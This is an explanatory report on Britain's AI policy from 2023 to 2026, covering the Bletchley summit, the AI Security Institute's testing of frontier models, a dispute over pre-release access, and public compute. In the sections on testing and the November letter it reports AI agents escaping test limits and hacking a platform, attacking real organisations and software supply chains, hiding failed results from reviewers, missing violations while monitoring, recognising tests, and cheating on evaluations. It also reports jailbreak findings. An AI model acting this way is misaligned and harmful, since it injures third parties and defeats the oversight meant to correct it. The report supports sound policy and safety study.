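# The United Kingdom's AI strategy as a middle power: the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute and sovereign compute

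## Britain's aims and the Bletchley summit

Since 2023, successive British governments have tried to influence how the most advanced AI develops and to make sure that the country can use it. Britain does this as a middle power, a state with enough wealth, expertise or standing to influence international outcomes but not enough to set them alone. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and British policy is unlikely to change that soon. Manthorpe still ranks Britain as "the leading middle power for AI" in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026.

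The case for that ranking starts with Britain's AI talent. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, is based in London, though Google, an American company, has owned it since 2014. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs does drug-discovery research in Britain, and Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, also point to AI infrastructure start-ups such as Fractile and OLIX. The security agencies are a less obvious asset. They know things about cyber-attacks and biological weapons that private companies don't, and anyone testing an AI model for those dangers needs that knowledge.

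The gaps are at least as large. Britain has no British-owned frontier laboratory and does not manufacture the advanced chips that AI runs on. Cavanaugh and Singer report that its industrial electricity costs three times the American price and that some data-centre projects face a fifteen-year wait for a grid connection. Britain will therefore mostly have to get the best AI from others, and they think it is unclear on what terms it can do so. They argue that Britain needs leverage, in the form of things that the United States and China want in return. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) gives much the same advice but puts more weight on alliances.

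British governments have sought that leverage by convening, testing and building. Convening means bringing states and companies together to agree on rules, or at least on what the problem is. Testing is the job of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, before release where possible. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Building means backing British AI firms and providing compute, the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The main programme for this work is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025.

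Three prime ministers have run the strategy. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, began it. Keir Starmer, of Labour, took over in July 2024, promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and resigned in June 2026 without passing them. Andy Burnham, previously mayor of Greater Manchester, succeeded him on 20 July 2026. Manthorpe had found that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

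Burnham nevertheless reorganised the government's AI work immediately. On his first day he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its duties among three other departments, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, already AI minister under Starmer, now attends Cabinet. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce followed four days later, led by Narayan and chaired by Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser. It is a small unit that answers to the prime minister, modelled on the Covid-era Vaccines Taskforce, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Its remit is growth and better public services, and safety came in mainly with AISI, which moved into the same central office. That office lost its full-time adviser at the end of September, when Jade Leung,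 the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, gave up both posts for personal reasons but kept two advisory ones, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The summit of November 2023

As a first step, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The roughly 150 attendees were ministers from 28 countries and the European Union, the heads of the leading AI companies, academics and representatives of some civil society groups. The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for the public, lists two risks: misuse, for instance by somebody planning a biological attack, and loss of control over systems that do not share human intentions.

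A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for it, explained its timing to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had spent six months testing its model GPT-4 before release. Clifford thought this was responsible but did not expect it to last, because OpenAI had no serious competitor. Once it did, each extra month of testing would delay getting customers by a month. He also said companies could not properly test for some dangers, especially those to national security, even if they wanted to.

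China was the most disputed guest. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation. In a letter quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she wrote that Beijing treats AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Similar worries had led Britain to strip Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) replied that a serious strategy has to begin with all the leading AI powers.

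Sunak let Chinese representatives take part in the first day of the summit and in the ministers' meeting on the second, but not in the leaders' session on testing. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that this had always been the plan. He said that Chinese AI companies had no customers abroad and Western ones had none in China, and that intrusive testing needs governments with a history of security cooperation. Aaron Bell, one of the MPs, pointed out that the commercial separation could change. The security argument is much harder to rebut than the commercial one, which was never a good argument about open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run them without permission, even in countries where the developer has no customers.

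All the countries present, including China and the United States, endorsed a joint statement, which the UK government (2023) published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ.

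The Bletchley Declaration was not binding. Its signatories "resolve" and "encourage", often "as appropriate", and it provides for no inspections or penalties. Clifford conceded that the negotiators had to keep it fairly general. He saw its achievement as the first shared account of what frontier AI is and why it might be dangerous, when even the definition had been contentious beforehand. That seems fair, though the signatories had not agreed on a shared policy.

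The agreement on testing was reached in the smaller session, where ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Sunak announced "a landmark agreement" to test models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious, saying that governments recognised a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results where they safely could. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Nobody set a minimum length for the tests or decided what should happen if a model did badly.

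The phrase about models developed within their countries is particularly awkward for Britain because it leaves the main responsibility for American models with the American government, though each government kept its responsibility to protect its own citizens from models used on its territory. A British institute that wants to see an American model before release therefore needs the goodwill of the company, and perhaps of the American government.

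Participants also discussed putting the voluntary commitments into law, presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, and testing models early in training. They left all of these tougher ideas for later summits.

### The critics and the organisers' reply

Two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and academics published an open letter to Sunak calling it "a closed door event" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*). They complained that it focused on speculative, remote dangers when people were already being fired by algorithm or unfairly profiled for loans. They also objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems.

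The UK government defended the summit's scope. It argued that bias, misinformation and job losses were serious, but that other bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on them, and a two-day discussion had to be small to be useful. Clifford rejected the split between near and distant risks, arguing that developers would release much stronger models within a year. He also pointed out that the programme included sessions on bias and discrimination. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science policy who had warned that civil society might be left out, told PoliticsHome that the range of voices had "pleasantly surprised" him.

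Later events have supported the organisers against the charge that the risks they focused on were remote. In November 2026, three years after the summit, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyber-attack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The summit was about this sort of misuse. But this does not help someone refused a loan, and those who wrote the letter could reasonably say that pointing to "other bodies" was a way of changing the subject.

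The complaint about corporate influence never got as good a reply, and Sunak's and Clifford's later jobs have kept it alive. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* describes him as the "driving force" behind the summit. Clifford has also taken a post at Anthropic. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called Clifford's post a global lobbying role and saw a clear conflict of interest with his continuing to chair ARIA, a public research funding agency. Neither appointment is evidence that Anthropic steered the 2023 summit, but they make it harder to persuade suspicious trade unionists that the government and AI companies kept their distance.

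### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government judged that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to leadership, and doubted that they would do so again. The later summits partly bear this out, because each host brought its own interests.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Of the later summits, it stayed closest to the original subject. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, stating what level of risk from a model they would refuse to accept. Civil society groups wanted such commitments to be mandatory, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

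At the Paris summit in February 2025, France widened the agenda to public services, the future of work, and innovation and culture, alongside trust in AI and global governance. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. A British government spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. That same month, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons observed that both steps drew comment because Britain had championed safety at Bletchley. The stated reasons for not signing are at least consistent with Bletchley, where security was central. They also put Britain on Washington's side of the argument, and it is hard to tell from outside whether security or alignment with Washington weighed more.

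By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, Britain's announcements were mostly about growth, jobs and development. In *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), the UK government promised support for AI in 40 African languages and for a computing hub at the University of Cape Town. These may be good projects, but they have little to do with who checks a frontier model before its release.

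### What convening has changed

The International AI Safety Report is probably the most lasting result of the Bletchley summit. Sunak proposed it on the model of the UN's climate science panel, and his government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead it. Cavanaugh and Singer write that more than 100 experts have worked on it and that over 30 governments nominated its advisory panel. The report gives officials in countries without their own specialists a common account of the evidence, but does not oblige them to act on it.

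Bletchley also led to the creation of national AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States each announced one there, which CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts among the summit's major tangible results. In Seoul, the ten countries from the testing session and the EU agreed to link their work. Britain and Canada renewed their ties in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists sharing information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges. The cooperation presumably works because these countries already trusted each other.

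Companies have a mixed record on their commitments. Anthropic gave AISI early access to its Mythos models in 2026, and Cavanaugh and Singer say that no other body outside the United States received it. But in August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety testing at the time. Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and because they are voluntary, there is nobody to settle the dispute.

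A worse case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Three years after Bletchley, committee chair Onwurah asked Narayan in her letter which reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### The planned G20 compact

Burnham now wants a larger agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and in September 2026 he offered the country as an "honest broker" for a global deal, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave MPs the outline of a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four principles:

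- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- Shared benefit: AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The immediate prompt was a letter from AISI, dated the day before, warning that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham admitted the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. AISI is therefore due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Companies have meanwhile signed another set of promises. LaCasse's *UK secures latest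 AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among those that accepted ten principles in December, after a meeting with King Charles III.

The government has also decided to seek international agreement before bringing in its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense because a British law would reach only part of what American companies do. But if the talks stall, Britain could end 2027 without an agreement or a law.

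They could easily stall. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. The G20 reached a consensus on emerging technologies in September 2026, but IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) describes principles for speeding up innovation and investment, which are much easier to agree on than outside inspection.

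Independent verification looks like the hardest of the four. Britain got its testing agreement in 2023 by holding that session without China, which is a member of the G20. Clifford told MPs at the time that China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as the West, though he hoped the standards might converge. If that is still right, Burnham can expect at most common standards that each country applies to its own companies.

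## How the AI Security Institute gets and tests models

Britain already does some independent verification, provided the developers cooperate. AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had £100 million of public money and a chair from outside the civil service, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 more researchers and begun testing models before release, and by May it had announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, according to its progress reports.

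Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, gave the institute its present name in February 2025. He added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and promised closer work with the defence and security agencies. He also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle called the changes a logical next step and said the institute's work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had cut bias from the remit. The new name could also be seen as a gesture to the Trump administration, which dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later.

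Kyle was mostly right about continuity. In mid-2026 AISI still listed research on alignment (whether AI systems behave as intended), human control of AI, and how AI influences people's views. Much of this research goes beyond security in the ordinary sense. But Birtwistle also had a point, because the list did not include bias.

AISI says its funding is £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, including a set of supercomputers called the AI Research Resource. These resources are large for a government body of this kind but very small compared with what AI developers spend. The November 2026 Budget provided another £500 million, but the Prime Minister's Office says this must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

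### How a test works

When a developer agrees to a test, it gives AISI access to a model that is not yet on sale, and sometimes lets it see more than a customer ever would. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how, in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to probe and strengthen their safeguards. Depth of access matters because when a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, an ordinary user can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer, and the two fail in different ways.

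AISI then tests the model for several dangers. For cyber misuse, it sets "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text. It also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. It can quickly test knowledge of biology or chemistry by asking the model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. Testing persuasion requires experiments with people. For loss of control, AISI checks whether a model can copy itself, do AI research unaided, evade monitoring or sabotage safety work.

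Much of this runs on Inspect, software that AISI wrote and released free in 2024. A researcher uses it to define a task, give the model tools such as a command line, and let the model work in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A fixed rule or a second model then marks the result. Inspect may be the most widely used thing AISI has made. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, some of them American.

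Staff read the transcripts of what the model did as well as checking its score, because a model that gets the answer in a way the testers didn't intend earns marks for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

AISI uses the results to advise the company and to brief British ministers and officials. The company can then repair a safeguard, add monitoring, or delay or restrict the release. It can also release the model unchanged, because AISI has no veto. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests, but outsiders can rarely tell what a company fixed as a result. AISI publishes some findings and shares some with allied governments. Under a May 2026 agreement, described in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the British and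 Australian institutes share information on what frontier models can do.

### What AISI has found

In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of evaluations. Models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about a tenth of the time in early 2024 and about half the time in 2025. AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but this was taking them longer. The time an expert needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting forbidden answers, rose from minutes to several hours between two models released six months apart.

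That is real progress, though a serious attacker can spend several hours on an attack. In February 2026 AISI described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time experts need to find a jailbreak may soon stop being a good measure of safety.

In a larger study, on persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, AISI researchers and their colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 models about 707 political issues. How developers prompted a model and trained it after its initial training affected its persuasiveness more than whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

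AISI's test results changed fastest in cybersecurity in 2026. In March it reported tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that the models attack in multiple steps. The next month it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at these attacks than earlier models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish. A simulated network is probably easier to attack than a real one that people are defending, but a government still needs this kind of evidence before such a model goes on sale.

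The scores also depend on how much the tester spends. An AI agent works through a problem by producing text, which uses computing time, and a standard test stops it at a set limit. When AISI raised the limits, it found changes in how capable the models looked, how hard a task they could solve, and how fast the most advanced models seemed to be improving. In a July 2026 briefing, AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A low score may only reflect the tester's budget, and a hostile state could spend more. AISI has since released a tool that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is good enough.

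Testing can itself be dangerous. In the summer of 2026 AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and built a simulation to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. In that simulation OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI deserves credit for its openness, but many incidents like this would make companies less willing to trust it with unreleased models.

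### The access dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved partners only. American organisations had tested it beforehand, but AISI had not. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only "a set of US organisations" had the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

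British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office was calmer in public, pointing out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release. Because OpenAI gave AISI access in the same week that Anthropic denied it, the problem could still have been limited to Anthropic.

It soon looked wider than that. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took the request to cover that week's launches. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of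 the National Cyber Director and that a British official had confirmed it to Bloomberg. AISI could presumably still use any model on public sale, like any other customer, but it stood to lose early and deeper access.

The main American argument was about security. Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were safe before its partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A US executive order already asked participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain models before any trusted partner got them, as FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains. President Trump also complained more broadly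 that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. AISI's accident that summer probably added to the concern. But these risks justify only a short delay, perhaps a very short one for a close intelligence ally. "Globalist" is an odd description of an institute that belongs to a single government. The claim about policy also seems inconsistent with the test of GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with it.

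On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, took this as a sign of a softer line on international safety work, and noted that Trump's AI task force had told developers two days before to report security incidents. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called it "a big win for the UK". The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", both of whose permission AISI had needed.

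Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption had begun at least three weeks earlier.

### Voluntary access or a legal power

AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. Only legislation could give it that power, and the bill Starmer promised has still not appeared. In her September letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers' own pre-release tests were robust enough, and requested an answer by 18 September. The Politico report six days after that deadline made the question more pressing.

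In proposals from October, ministers are considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider regime around it. The bill sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers want to find ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to protect those services against AI systems that evade human oversight. The changes might help officials learn of problems sooner, but they would not require developers to give AISI access to their models.

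Narayan has said that the government will legislate "wherever necessary", but AISI is more careful. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's announcement, says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. AISI depends on developers' invitations, so it could hardly say otherwise. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

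A statute requiring tests would treat all developers alike, so no company could gain a few weeks on its rivals by skipping them. Parliament could also decide what should happen after a bad result. The usual objection is that developers might launch late in Britain or not at all. Businesses and public services would then have to wait for tools that their competitors already had. Meta withheld a new model from the European Union in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. A similar threat would be more credible in Britain because it is a smaller market than the EU, though less credible from Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

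The autumn dispute points to a bigger difficulty, because by late September the obstacle was the White House. Under a British law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced contradictory demands from two governments. They would almost certainly have obeyed the American one, which had already restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June. A legal power would therefore help against a reluctant company but do little against Washington. It would still have some value, since nobody has established whether a reluctant company or Washington kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

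Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, with Inspect as the common standard and official certification for firms trusted to examine AI in critical infrastructure. They also want more research on how to verify developers' claims about their systems and trace what AI agents do. They admit that helping to build this industry would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

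AISI needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model or one that is already on sale, and in July it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. Testing after release is a sensible fallback, but a poor substitute for seeing a model first. Any warning then comes when customers, including hostile ones, already have the model, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model. Foreign governments probably also listen to AISI partly because it has seen things they have not.

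### The letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent the letter that prompted Burnham's outline of the compact. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI could outpace human control, citing companies' growing use of AI to build the next AI. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives two of the figures behind the warning. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its human researchers' pay, excluding shares. If this trend continues, AI development could speed up and be done largely by AI systems, while people become less able to monitor them.

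AISI's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Faisal also reports, suggests that using AI for the monitoring would not be a simple solution. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it also saw the written reasoning. In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, so good results, on which AISI's whole method relies, are weaker evidence than they used to be.

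De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about the forecast, in the passage that Burnham read to MPs and The Straits Times reported. Their uncertainty is warranted because the two companies measured AI's share of their research in different ways, and a few months of rapid growth can't show whether it will last. De Zoete and Burnikell were much more certain that there are currently "no known methods" for making sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

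## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and sovereign compute

AISI can tell ministers what other countries' models do, but it gives Britain no AI of its own. Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, Sunak's former summit representative, to write a plan to address this. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) appeared that January with 50 recommendations in three parts. The first part covers what AI developers need, mainly compute, data, skilled people and workable regulation. The second is about getting public services and businesses to use AI. The third contains a single recommendation, to create a state unit that backs British AI companies.

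Ministers accepted 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), they only partly accepted a scheme to license British media for AI training and another to attract graduates of the top AI universities through the immigration system. They sent a third proposal, on copyright, to consultation. They also said they intended to make AISI a statutory body, which would have needed the legislation that never came.

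The slogan "AI maker, not AI taker", as Clifford defined it, covers more than building a British ChatGPT. Britain should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI" and have "national champions at critical layers of the AI stack". In return it would get a share of the profits and some influence over AI's values, safety and governance. The stack runs from chips and data centres to models and the products that use them, so a chip designer could be a champion. Later in the document, though, Clifford wrote that "we need companies at the frontier", which is a far more expensive aim, and counted DeepMind among the "local AI winners" although Google owns it. A minister can therefore claim to be making Britain an AI maker by funding a chip start-up, by persuading an American laboratory to expand in London, or by paying for a British frontier model. Governments have so far mostly done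 the first two.

Clifford also sorted compute into three kinds by who controls it. The public sector owns or allocates "sovereign" compute. Private companies own "domestic" compute, which only has to be in Britain, and "international" compute comes through agreements with friendly countries. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest. Politicians have not kept to these terms. Starmer called a planned data centre at Loughton, north-east of London, the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). By Clifford's definition it was domestic, because the British start-up Nscale was developing it and Microsoft was going to rent the capacity.

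### The first year

In January 2026 the government announced that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) lists some solid achievements. The Isambard-AI supercomputer was running in Bristol, AI was helping to read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, and companies had delivered more than a million free AI courses. The government had also designated five AI Growth Zones, where data-centre developers get help with planning and power.

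City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026), an outside assessment from the same month, was less positive. It found that the money seemed to have arrived, with leading British AI firms having raised over £20 billion privately, but questioned "whether the plumbing is keeping up". Both accounts can be right because the government was counting actions. Clifford had recommended establishing Growth Zones, and naming five of them met that recommendation without any construction. The government still listed moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work to be done.

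### The public machines

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) began as two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. Both were built with public money, and the universities house and run them. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, provides the service with Nvidia, HPE, Dell and Intel, according to Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI*. British public bodies therefore decide who uses the machines, but American companies supply the technology.

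The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) explains how users get computing time. Academics, public bodies and companies can apply for short projects through a general track. Researchers compete for longer allocations in calls on set subjects such as nuclear fusion, new materials or medicine. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, the state investor that Clifford recommended, have guaranteed capacity that they allocate themselves. The government's principle is "inclusivity, but not equality", meaning that anyone may apply but a few ambitious projects should get most of the capacity.

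Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Each contains a GPU, the type of processor that does most AI computation, and running continuously they would supply about 47 million GPU hours a year. Meta reported that the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took about 31 million GPU hours to train on chips of the same generation. Isambard-AI could have done the same in roughly eight months if it had no failures and no other users. Training a rival to the frontier models of late 2026 on it isn't realistic. It is much better suited to smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing open-weight model or training a scientific one. MACE, a Cambridge model that simulates materials atom by atom, has already received public compute.

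The government wants to expand the AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second, and "AI" means that the calculations are low-precision, which is good enough for training models. Ministers often cite £2 billion for this twentyfold expansion, but the roadmap gives the AIRR a little over half of that and up to £750 million to a separate machine in Edinburgh. The 2025 baseline is at least an honest one. Public AI capacity was only 2 exaFLOPS in 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: infographic* (2026), so a twentyfold increase from that level would have looked half complete as soon as Isambard-AI came online.

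Clifford thought the expansion was affordable because he assumed that better chips would provide eight times as much computing power per pound by 2030, so twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much. But everyone else can buy those chips too. He also assumed that AI's compute requirements would keep growing fourfold each year, or about a thousandfold over the five years to 2030. A twentyfold increase covers little more than two years of that growth. Clifford wrote that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his own figures it would fall behind even if it met this target.

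The government set aside up to £250 million to rent cloud capacity and ordered a sixfold expansion at Cambridge, where a new machine called Zenith had joined Dawn by June 2026. The 420 exaFLOPS will be spread over several machines and rented capacity, so no single training run could use all of it.

### Edinburgh's supercomputer

Simulations of the climate or a fusion reactor need high-precision arithmetic. An exascale computer performs a quintillion high-precision calculations per second. Isambard-AI cannot do this, as its 21 AI exaFLOPS refer to lower-precision calculations. In 2023, Sunak's government chose Edinburgh as the site of Britain's first exascale computer. Labour cancelled the £800 million project in August 2024, saying that the previous government had never allocated the money.

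techUK, the technology industry's trade body, complained in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* of "no mention at all" of the exascale programme. This was slightly unfair to Clifford, who noted that he had not considered exascale needs and urged ministers to settle the question soon. In June 2025 they committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The roadmap doesn't give its speed in exaFLOPS, but projects a capacity that would have put it among the world's top five in 2025. The machine is due in 2027, but ARCHER2, which it replaces, had funding only until November 2026, so scientists face a gap unless ARCHER2 keeps running.

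### The Sovereign AI Unit

The government created the Sovereign AI Unit in response to the Action Plan's last recommendation. The unit began work in 2025 with modest projects, including £8 million for a dataset to help AI find new drugs. It also formed partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere. The government said these would give Britain a "stake" in frontier AI, but the word is misleading because their stated purpose was to make sure the companies invested and stayed in Britain.

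The unit's investment fund opened on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million, under the venture capitalist James Wise. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes it as a venture capital fund with the power of the state behind it. It can buy shares in a company, give it time on the AIRR, get its foreign recruits a visa decision within a working day, and help it find customers in government.

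It bought its first shares in Callosum, a London company whose software lets different kinds of chip work together. Six more start-ups received compute:

- Prima Mente builds biological models for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's.
- Doubleword helps organisations run AI models on their own secure systems.
- Cosine makes coding agents for defence and other regulated industries.
- Cursive, which former DeepMind researchers founded, works on agents that learn from use.
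- Odyssey develops models that learn from sights and sounds as well as words.
- Twig Bio uses AI to engineer microbes for manufacturing.

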